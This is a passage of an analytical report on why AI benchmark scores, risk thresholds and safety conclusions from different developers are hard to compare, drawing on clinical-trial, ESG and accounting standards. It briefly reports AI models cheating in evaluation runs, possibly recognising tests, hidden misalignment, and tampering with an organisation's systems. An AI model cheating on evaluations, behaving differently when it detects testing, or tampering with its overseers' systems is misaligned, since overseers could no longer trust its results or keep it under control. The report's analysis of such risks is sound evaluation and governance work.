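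A setting missing from the database may still have been published in a system card or an appendix, because the database takes its results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. For example, Anthropic's notes on Claude 4 describe the tools, the task count and the use of repeated attempts, but a record copied from a leaderboard might contain only the score. Outside testers may also have no temperature to report, because some developers don't let users set it for their reasoning models.

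The audit's harshest finding about developers comes from 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider reported. The developers' records had none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the outsiders' records had 16.6% of them on average. Outsiders often use standard testing software that saves its settings in a form the database can read, whereas developers more often describe their settings in prose. The finding therefore shows that developers' settings are missing from the database, but not how many of those settings developers kept secret.

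The completeness figures have a similar limitation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 fields filled in, or about three. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from the service that supplies most of the background information, so the low median may reflect gaps in the database as much as gaps in the benchmarks' own documentation.

Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps come from the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is a fair point for anyone comparing thousands of scores, who can't search every appendix by hand. A patient reader studying two models can use a setting reported in a footnote, but a regulator or researcher following the whole industry needs it in a common, machine-readable field.

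Labels for who reported a score can also leave out important details. METR tested Sol as an outsider, but its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that it understood the review to be a check for confidential information. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

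### What a reader can correct

Readers can correct some differences with arithmetic if developers publish enough detail. Other differences remain even after a full description.

| Source of difference | What full disclosure allows | What needs another test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and effort | Choosing matching results, if the developer reports several | A result for a version or setting that nobody tested |
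| Tasks left out | An exact comparison on shared tasks; otherwise a range | The score on the missing tasks |
| Harness | Seeing that the set-ups differ | The size of the effect on each model |
| Number of attempts | Recalculating from the result of every attempt | More attempts than the developer made |
| Scoring rule | Applying another rule to recorded runs | Runs to replace those that cheating spoiled |
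| Sampling error | Calculating the margin | Reducing the margin, with more tasks or repeated runs |

The most useful disclosure is a file with the result of every attempt at every task. Readers could use it to compare scores on the same subset of tasks, count only first attempts, calculate margins of error and, if the file marked runs that involved cheating, apply a different rule to them. Developers could publish the file without revealing the tasks if all testers used the same number for each task. Shared numbering wouldn't restrict how anyone trains or tests a model.

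Readers could not learn from such a file how Claude would have done in OpenAI's harness, or how another model would have done with the features that helped Astra. Somebody has to test those combinations, which can be expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra, on two harnesses at six effort settings, cost about $359,000 in total.

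## Can risk levels and safety conclusions be compared?

Readers with a file of every attempt could recalculate a model's score, but they still wouldn't know whether the model is too dangerous to release. Developers answer that question with a risk level, such as "Critical", or a verdict, such as "low", and each company defines these terms for itself.

A conclusion about risk depends on test results and on the developer's judgments about which harms to consider, who might cause them, what those people could do without the model, and how far safeguards would stop them. Two companies with identical test scores could therefore reach different conclusions about the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic also writes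 that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### What the levels mean

The table compares Anthropic's definitions of biological and cyber risk with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Level | Harm or ability described | Actor assumed | Baseline |
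|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological: High | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological: Critical | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new one without human help | An expert, or the model itself with equipment | None in the definition |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None in the definition |
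| Anthropic, CB-2 | Developing and using new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, cyber: High | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | None named | Existing limits on the scale of attacks |
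| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model, with little or no human help | None in the definition |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" from high-impact attacks | None named | No generative AI |

Anthropic has no row for cyber risk because the four capability thresholds in its policy cover only the two kinds of weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. It addresses cyberattacks in other documents, including its California compliance framework.

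The choice of baseline alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20% with the best AI models of 2023, and 35% with a new model. The new model's gain is 25 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only 15 over the 2023 one. A company that treated a gain of 20 points as dangerous would therefore judge the model dangerous only if it used the 2021 baseline.

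The scale of harm also varies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 sets a much higher threshold for CB-2. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

All three companies define these levels by what a model could do without safeguards. They consider safeguards in a later step, which Google calls a residual risk assessment. Google may also conclude that releasing its model adds little risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. A competitor's release could therefore change Google's conclusion about a model that has not changed.

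Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses. A company has more reason to interpret a threshold narrowly when crossing it is burdensome, so two companies' labels can differ partly because they carry different obligations.

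Even one company's label can change meaning between reports. Anthropic (2026) lists a May revision of its threshold for novel weapons, which ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* also records. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model able to replace the world-leading specialists such a project would need. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a reader comparing reports from April and June would still need to check whether "below CB-2" meant the same in both. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, so its definitions may change too.

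### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and judged that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It rated the model's risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as "low". The "Critical" and "low" ratings are for different risks, so comparing them does not show which model is more dangerous.

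OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical rating as a claim about ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's policy has no matching threshold, so Opus 5.5 has no cyber level to compare with Astra's. Readers have to compare test results instead, and those were produced by different methods.

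The biological levels are easier to match. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level both concern people with basic technical training, and neither requires the weapon to be new. If OpenAI rated a model High in biology and Anthropic rated one CB-1, readers could reasonably treat the ratings as similar, though Anthropic's definition includes using the weapon and OpenAI's covers only creating it.

Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level in biology overlap less. A model that could take a well-funded team from designing a new pandemic agent to releasing it would probably meet both definitions. A model that could produce a known, regulated agent from start to finish without human help would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because the agent isn't new. So Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 doesn't show that OpenAI would have rated it below Critical.

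Anthropic's "low" rating has no counterpart among OpenAI's capability levels, because it reflects monitoring and other precautions as well as what the models can do. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its rating in August from "very low" to "low" for risks such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, citing recent security incidents. SC Media calls this category Threat Model 2, but the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) labels misalignment in high-stakes settings "Autonomy threat model 1". Readers who know the rating only from the news could easily attach it to the wrong risk.

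More recent figures show how much safeguards matter to a verdict. In October Anthropic published results for Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattacks with several stages, under different levels of access for security professionals. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026):

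| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access, for vetted defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised mock attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a success rate of 67.6% with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. For a model like this, one company could truthfully report a success rate of 68% and another 0%, depending on whether they were describing the model's ability or the product most customers can use.

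### "Reached" and "cannot rule out"

Companies also differ in how much evidence they need before they say a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It did not say that the model met that threshold until 1 September, after further tests.

OpenAI sometimes applies the higher level before it has direct evidence that a model belongs there. Anthropic, by contrast, determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, while warning that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It responded by publishing a separate report on the risk of sabotage. Given the same ambiguous results, one company could therefore announce that it was treating its model as above a threshold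 while the other announced that its model was below.

A common field could separate these cases with little extra work. For each threshold, the developer would choose one of three answers: the evidence shows that the model has crossed it, the evidence cannot rule this out, or the evidence rules it out. Each company could keep its own thresholds and its own policy for when it isn't sure.

### One legal definition of catastrophe

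A law can give every developer the same definition of catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 does. Companies have responded by writing additional documents. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as existential threats, and addresses statutory definitions elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice, uses the California law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. It warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would count as severe under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars specified in the *Preparedness Framework*.

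The legal definition changed OpenAI's capability levels much less than it changed the company's description of harm. The new framework sorts risks into three tiers, and for biological and cyber risk, Tier 3 repeats the older Critical level almost word for word. Tier 2 in biology is nearly identical to High. In cyber, Tier 2 refers to small organisations gaining ability, whereas the older definition of High doesn't specify an actor. This makes sense if OpenAI thinks the same abilities could cause harms of either size. But it also means a shared definition of catastrophe won't by itself give companies shared risk levels.

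SB 53 also leaves probability to judgement. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, so two companies could agree that an attack would kill 50 people but disagree about whether it was likely enough to count.

### Mapping company levels to common harms

Regulators could instead write short descriptions of harm and ask each company which of its levels covers each one. Based on the three frameworks, part of such a table might look like this:

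| Common description | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make a known biological weapon | High | CB-1 | CBRN level 1, if the extra harm is severe |
| Helps a well-funded team develop and release a new pandemic agent | Critical | CB-2 | No separate level |
| Produces a known, regulated biological agent without human help | Critical | No separate level | No separate level |
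| Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended computers | High | No separate level | Cyber level 1, if the extra harm is severe |
| Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Critical | No separate level | Cyber level 1, if the extra harm is severe |

If Google announced that a model had reached its cyber level, readers would know that the model could help cause severe harm, but not whether OpenAI would call it High or Critical. A gap in Anthropic's column means only that its policy has no level for reporting that risk, not that its models lack the ability or that the company ignores the risk.

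The table would need a date and version number for each framework, because one revised threshold could make an entry wrong. The table also depends on who decides whether two definitions are close enough to share a row. If companies filled in their own columns, they might choose the milder of two plausible matches. An agency could instead publish the whole table and let the companies dispute it.

### Claims, evidence, assumptions and doubt

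Some conclusions are too complicated for a table of levels. For these, a format could prescribe the order of an argument: what the developer claims, what evidence supports it, what the argument assumes and what remains uncertain. Here is how two claims about the September models might fit that structure:

| Part | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 with Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Anthropic can safely give vetted defenders more access |
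| Evidence | OpenAI's tests and expert assessments | Safeguards blocked 46 of 50 trials |
| Assumptions | The user has suitable tools and access | The ten challenges resemble real attacks, and vetting keeps most attackers out |
| Remaining doubt | How many systems are "many", and how well protected they are | Four trials succeeded, and an attacker could keep trying |

This layout makes it clear that the first claim is about ability and the second is about the safety of a service. It also makes arguments easier to test. If each attempt under Defense Access had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic would then have to rely on vetting and on noticing repeated attempts, and a careful report would list both among its assumptions.

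Parts of this structure already exist. When a model reaches a critical level, Google supplements its assessment with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI documents why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* builds its case on misalignment from eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and lists limitations such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

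Numbered claims let readers find the step they doubt, but readers still have to guess what words such as "unlikely" mean. Anthropic claims that a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its catastrophic effects are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose the second phrase means a 60% chance. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance that the misalignment exists and its effects aren't mitigated is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, that chance is 2%. Companies could agree on the probabilities these words stand for without agreeing on what level of risk is acceptable. A range would often be more honest than a single figure, which might overstate how precise the estimate is.

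### A common report on internal use

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, has proposed a common standard for one kind of safety conclusion. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, covers the period when a company uses a model itself before releasing it or without ever doing so. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

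SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all deal with risks from the internal use of AI models. Maheshwari and colleagues designed one report to suit all three. A developer would write it whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use was safe. The report could generally focus on the most capable or riskiest model.

The standard organises risks by three risk factors and two threat vectors, or routes to harm, one of which is an insider threat. In this scheme, harm requires all three factors and at least one route. For each of the six combinations of factor and route, the standard lists key indicators that the developer should report.

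If harm requires all three factors, a developer can argue for safety by showing that any one of them is absent. One company might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, but its next model might have one. Another might argue that its controls would stop the model from using such an ability, but that argument could fail if the controls broke down. A common grid would show regulators which argument each company relied on, even if both rated their risk as "low".

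The standard does more to align what developers report than how they measure it. Two developers could measure the same indicator differently, and one might call a result "low" that the other would call "moderate". The public would also see less than regulators, because Maheshwari and colleagues intend the insider-threat indicators mainly for confidential submission. That seems sensible, since a detailed account of weak internal controls could help someone exploit them, but it prevents outside researchers from checking part of the conclusion.

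### Should companies share thresholds?

Differences between thresholds can be useful while nobody knows which thresholds are right. If every company had adopted the same threshold and it had been too high, all of them could have released dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Separate frameworks let companies try different approaches and borrow the better ones. Google's lower tracked level, for instance, covers harms that its critical levels would not. An early common rule might have discouraged Google from trying this, or fixed a definition like CB-2 that its author later rewrote.

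People learn much less from differences between developers' approaches if they can't tell what those differences are. Suppose developers A and B both use science graduates as the actor and a world without generative AI as the baseline, and both describe the model before safeguards. A treats a doubling of the graduates' success rate as dangerous, and B a fivefold increase. If a model triples the rate, A reports that it has crossed the threshold and B reports that it hasn't. Because the definitions match, readers can see that the companies agree about the model and disagree about how cautious to be.

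This reply is convincing for fields that only need a clear statement, such as who the actor is and whether safeguards were on. It is less convincing for the baseline. If A ran a human study whose comparison group had only a search engine, it can't restate the result against the AI models of 2023 without recruiting another group. Requiring a common baseline would then dictate how companies measure risk. Regulators could avoid this by requiring each company to state its baseline and asking for a common one only in new studies.

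Companies that set their own thresholds can also move them when it suits them. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that leading developers had weakened earlier pledges to pause. The seven reviewers gave the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades of B-, C+ and C, and the index recommended that all three adopt measurable or quantitative thresholds. Numerical thresholds would be harder to change unnoticed, but they would help with comparison only if companies agreed on what to measure.

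The companies themselves have asked for some alignment. In its policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. In September, OpenAI called for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared definitions of evidence would leave each company's thresholds unchanged, while agreed baselines would set a minimum for safeguards that every company had to meet.

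## Do reporting standards make disclosure fuller and more comparable?

Companies that ask for shared definitions assume that a standard changes what organisations report. The longest record on this in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has published three times since 2023. Medicine, sustainability ratings and accounting have dealt with the same problem for longer.

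### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about the company and its flagship model. Each indicator is worth one point, and one of them is whether the company discloses the computation used in the model's final training run. Two team members scored each company independently. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

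| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 occurred because companies began compiling the information themselves. Each company reported on all 100 indicators and, on average, released previously unpublished facts on 16.6 of them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, improves transparency. That is plausible for these new facts, since companies published them in reports they wrote for the index.

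But the effect depends on companies agreeing to answer. The team contacted 19 companies in 2024 and got 14 reports, but in 2025 it contacted 23 and got only seven. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Secretive companies may be less willing to write a report, so this gap doesn't show that writing one doubles a company's transparency. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether a company releases its model's weights (its learned parameters). The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, so the first group was probably somewhat more open to begin with.

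Developers say least about what goes into a model and what happens after its release. On average, they met 15% of the indicators on the properties of their training data, 25% on how people use the model, 26% on compute and 29% on the model's impact. They met 69% of the indicators on release, which cover items such as terms of use and change logs. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute were among the most secretive about it.

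Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers could not tell how much of a high score might come from memorised answers.

Companies withhold some of this information deliberately. Google told the researchers that exact compute figures, combined with other facts about a model, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect proprietary information. A common list of questions makes such refusals visible, but companies can still refuse to answer.

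### Why three averages don't make a trend

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which launched the index, set two aims that are hard to combine: showing whether developers become more transparent over time, and changing the indicators as AI changes. The researchers kept the same 100 indicators in 2024. In 2025 they wrote 55 new ones, adapted 36 and left nine unchanged.

Some indicators also became stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

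The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025, and all four scored below the average. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged about 55 points in 2024 and 49 in 2025. This six-point fall is much smaller than the 17-point fall in the overall average, and some of it may come from the new indicators. Scores among the nine moved in both directions, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

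Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cites the fall from 58 to 40 as evidence that overall disclosure has declined. Wan and colleagues also describe a decline, but they list changes in indicators, companies and reporting methods that may have contributed to it.

Individual facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Neither company disclosed the same information for its 2025 flagship. Mistral's case is less clear because its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship was closed. The company had changed which product it put forward as well as how much it disclosed.

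### Points for answering

An indicator records whether a company disclosed something, not whether its answer is comparable with other companies' answers. IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer gave $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Writer's breakdown has no entry for data, so readers can't tell whether it spent almost nothing on data or counted that spending elsewhere. Both companies gave a cost in dollars, but they had no common rule about what to count.

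A company can earn a point without giving a figure. If a developer trains on another firm's computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, the researchers award the point as long as the developer says so and names the firm that has the information. This is a fair way to score openness, but two companies with the same point may have given readers very different amounts of information, and the total score doesn't show this.

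For the 2025 edition, the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator for the first time. The companies' answers became more standardised, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the samples. IBM followed the sample format for almost every indicator. The samples may also help readers find the same fact in two reports, but they didn't give IBM and Writer a common definition of cost.

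Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored an average of 11.2 points higher than those that didn't, counting xAI as a signatory. Wan and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the code, which appeared after companies had prepared their reports. IBM's score of 95 also accounts for much of the gap. The other seven signatories averaged about 38, four points above the non-signatories.

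The next edition may provide a better test. The researchers aligned some indicators with the training data summary that the EU requires, and they expect the law to raise scores from 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues found that leading developers had published no such summaries by March 2026, so any rise may depend on enforcement.

### A checklist for clinical trials

Medical researchers have used a common checklist, CONSORT (the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), since 1996 to report randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's reason for the checklist, that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

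The 2010 version has a 25-item checklist and a diagram of how patients moved through the trial. The checklist covers what researchers report, not how they run the trial. For example, they must report who knew which treatment each patient was getting, because doctors who know may judge the results differently. If everyone knew, the researchers can still comply by saying so. STREAM takes the same approach to AI tests.

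*Guidelines for Reporting Medical Research*, a critical appraisal of such checklists, argues that CONSORT also indirectly influences how researchers design and conduct trials, and treats this influence as CONSORT's main aim. A researcher who knows that a journal will ask about a safeguard has a reason to include it. A graded form might similarly influence how AI developers test their models.

The evidence that CONSORT makes reports fuller is encouraging but weak. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* (Turner, Moher and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2006 review of journals that had endorsed the checklist. The review found that using CONSORT was associated with better reporting, but some of the studies it relied on had poor methods.

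A later Cochrane review, a kind of systematic review that doctors often rely on, looked at completeness in more detail. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises its design. The review included studies that measured any of 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four more specific items about who knew which treatment participants received, and a total score. Measuring items separately matters because the total can rise while the most important item is still missing.

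Many authors still did not follow the checklist. *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, a study of trial reports in Cochrane reviews, cites the 2012 work's finding that adherence still had many flaws. It also gives an earlier count, in which only 263 of 469 trials from 2009 (56%) included the patient flow diagram. Nearly three decades after the first version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* still describes the completeness of trial reports as inadequate.

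The improvement may have been modest partly because endorsement can mean very little. In the 2006 review, a journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if it at least recommended the checklist to authors. The result therefore doesn't show how much a journal could achieve by refusing incomplete reports. AI developers face even less pressure when they publish their own system cards, because no editor can send the document back.

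Journals that endorse a checklist may already have had stricter editors, so comparing them with other journals can overstate the checklist's effect. Suppose trials in endorsing journals report 70% of the items and trials in other journals report 50%. If the figures before endorsement were 62% and 46%, the endorsing journals improved by eight points and the others by four. Endorsement could then explain about four points of the 20-point gap, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Randomly assigning some journals to require the checklist would give a more reliable estimate, since the groups would then differ only by chance apart from the checklist.

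### What trials have that AI tests lack

Complete reports are more useful in medicine because trials share statistical conventions. Each trial has its own comparison group, and researchers usually express the result as a difference or ratio between groups. Suppose 20% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients relapse in one trial, and 5% and 10% relapse in another trial with healthier patients. The treated patients' relapse rates can't be compared directly, but both treatments halved the risk.

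An AI benchmark score doesn't come with a baseline measured under the same settings. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, but A allows one attempt per task and scores 50%, while B allows two and scores 75%. Each could also run the same older model under its own settings. If that model solves each task 40% of the time, it would score 40% under A's settings and 64% under B's. A's new model would then show a gain of 10 points and B's a gain of 11, so the misleading 25-point gap would shrink to one point without either developer changing its method.

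This would work less well when a setting, such as the harness, helps one model much more than another. Running the older model would also be a mild measurement requirement. Still, it suggests a way to compare results without requiring every developer to use the same harness.

Trials also have protocols, which state the main outcome before the results are known, so readers can check whether researchers changed it afterwards. STREAM similarly gives developers credit for registering beforehand which results would change their conclusion. Without an earlier plan to check against, even a report that seems complete may leave out a test that went badly.

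### Why raters disagree about the same company

Investors often buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. ESG raters disagree far more than credit raters do. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) calculated how much of this disagreement comes from measurement.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" compared six rating agencies' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

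Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement between agencies into three parts. *Scope* is disagreement over what to consider, as when one agency includes lobbying and another ignores it. *Measurement* is disagreement over how to assess the same thing. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave, and another by how many labour cases it faces in court. *Weight* is disagreement over how much each subject counts towards the total.

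To separate these parts, the researchers first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, averaging the indicators when an agency had several in one category. They then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced each agency's rating from its category scores. These weights reproduced the ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy. With a score and a weight for each category, the researchers could calculate how much each kind of difference contributed.

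In a simplified example, two invented agencies rate the same company. The first gives it 80 for its treatment of workers, 60 for pollution and 30 for lobbying, weighted 40%, 40% and 20%. The second ignores lobbying and measures the treatment of workers differently.

| Step | Rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First agency's rating | 62 | |
| Scope: drop lobbying and weight the other two subjects equally | 70 | +8 |
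| Measurement: replace 80 for treatment of workers with the second agency's 50 | 55 | −15 |
| Weight: count treatment of workers for 70% and pollution for 30% | 53 | −2 |

The final ratings differ by only nine points because the difference in scope partly offsets the larger difference in measurement. Two AI reports could look similar for the same reason.

In the real data, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Agreeing on weights would therefore have removed little of the disagreement. A common list of subjects would have removed the part due to scope, but not the larger part due to measurement. The researchers got consistent results with a different set of categories, and very similar ones with 2017 data.

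The shares depend on treating somewhat different indicators as measures of the same thing. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all the disagreement to scope. Anyone designing fields for AI reports faces the same choice. A broad field called "hacking ability" makes two developers' different tests look like disagreement about measurement, while a narrow field for each test may leave most of the fields blank.

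An agency's overall opinion of a company also seemed to influence its measurements. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after the researchers allowed for the company and category being rated. A similar tendency could affect people who grade AI companies' safety frameworks, which is a reason to use specific questions and more than one grader.

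In both ESG ratings and AI reports, several organisations use the same label for different measurements. But ESG agencies are outsiders rating the same companies, so their disagreements can't come from differences between the companies. When two AI developers each report on their own model, the gap between their scores reflects both differences between the models and differences in method. The Evaluation Cards audit is closer to the ESG case because it compared several organisations' scores for the same model.

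AI abilities are also easier to define than good corporate behaviour, at least when a test has correct answers. Judgements that a model is "safe enough" are more like ESG ratings, because readers can disagree about them even when they accept every fact in the report. The percentages from 2014 therefore don't show how much a common format would reduce disagreement about AI.

The researchers' advice is more transferable. *Aggregate Confusion* suggests that regulators could help by harmonising what companies disclose and setting common categories. But Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because this would lock in an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research on better ones. In a later article, also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) again favours standard disclosures by companies and warns that regulating how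 raters interpret them may hinder innovation.

For AI, this would mean that developers report the same kinds of facts about a model and its tests, and are free to judge what those facts imply. But some of the facts, such as training energy, are themselves measurements.

### Comparable accounts without uniform ones

Accountants distinguish comparability from uniformity. Suppose two companies each buy a van for €30,000. One drives it hard and expects to replace it after three years, while the other expects to keep it for six. If each spreads the cost over the time it expects to use the van, the first records €10,000 a year and the second €5,000. A rule requiring both to spread the cost over five years would give each €6,000 a year and hide a real difference between them.

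The flexible rule would let the first company report a higher profit by claiming that its van will last six years. To guard against this, accounting relies on disclosure of the method and on auditors who can challenge the estimate. Choosing between a shared harness and a developer's own involves the same trade-off.

IFRS 18, a new accounting standard, is meant to control presentation without removing such choices. The International Accounting Standards Board issued it in April 2024, and companies must apply it from January 2027. According to *Reshaping performance* (2026), a statement by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, the standard affects how companies present their performance but not how they measure it. Companies must sort income and expenses into three main categories (operating, investing and financing) and report subtotals, including operating profit.

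Many companies also publish profit figures of their own, with names such as "adjusted profit". XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* remarks that companies overwhelmingly present them outside the audited accounts. IFRS 18 lets companies keep these figures, but it requires a note in the accounts that:

- explains why management finds the figure useful and how the company calculates it;
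- reconciles it with the most directly comparable standard total, including the effect of each adjustment on tax;
- states that it reflects management's view and may not be comparable with similarly named figures elsewhere.

A company must also disclose changes in how it uses the measure from year to year. These rules can change how a reader compares companies. If one company reports an adjusted profit of €130 million and its rival reports €120 million, the first looks more profitable. But the reconciliations might show that the first company's standard operating profit was €100 million and its rival's was €110 million. The first company's adjusted profit was higher because it left out more of its costs.

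Financial accounts are all measured in money, so the first company can show that €30 million of excluded costs explains the whole difference between its two profit figures. Differences between training compute figures can be reconciled in the same way, but differences between most test scores can't.

IFRS 18 can also omit measurement rules because other accounting standards already cover measurement in areas such as inventories, leases and employee benefits. AI has very few equivalent standards.

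Even accounting standards can leave terms undefined. ESMA points out that IFRS 18 doesn't specifically define "cost of sales", so companies may need to use judgement about what it includes. They should then apply their definition consistently over time. This makes it easier to compare one company's results across years, but two companies may still define the term differently.

The new layout also takes work to adopt, although it doesn't change how companies measure anything. ESMA warns that companies may need to adjust their computer systems, because some will have to collect more detailed data. For certain items, such as gains and losses from exchange rates, the standard allows a simpler treatment if the normal one would involve undue cost or effort. The EU's training-data template makes a similar allowance for older models.

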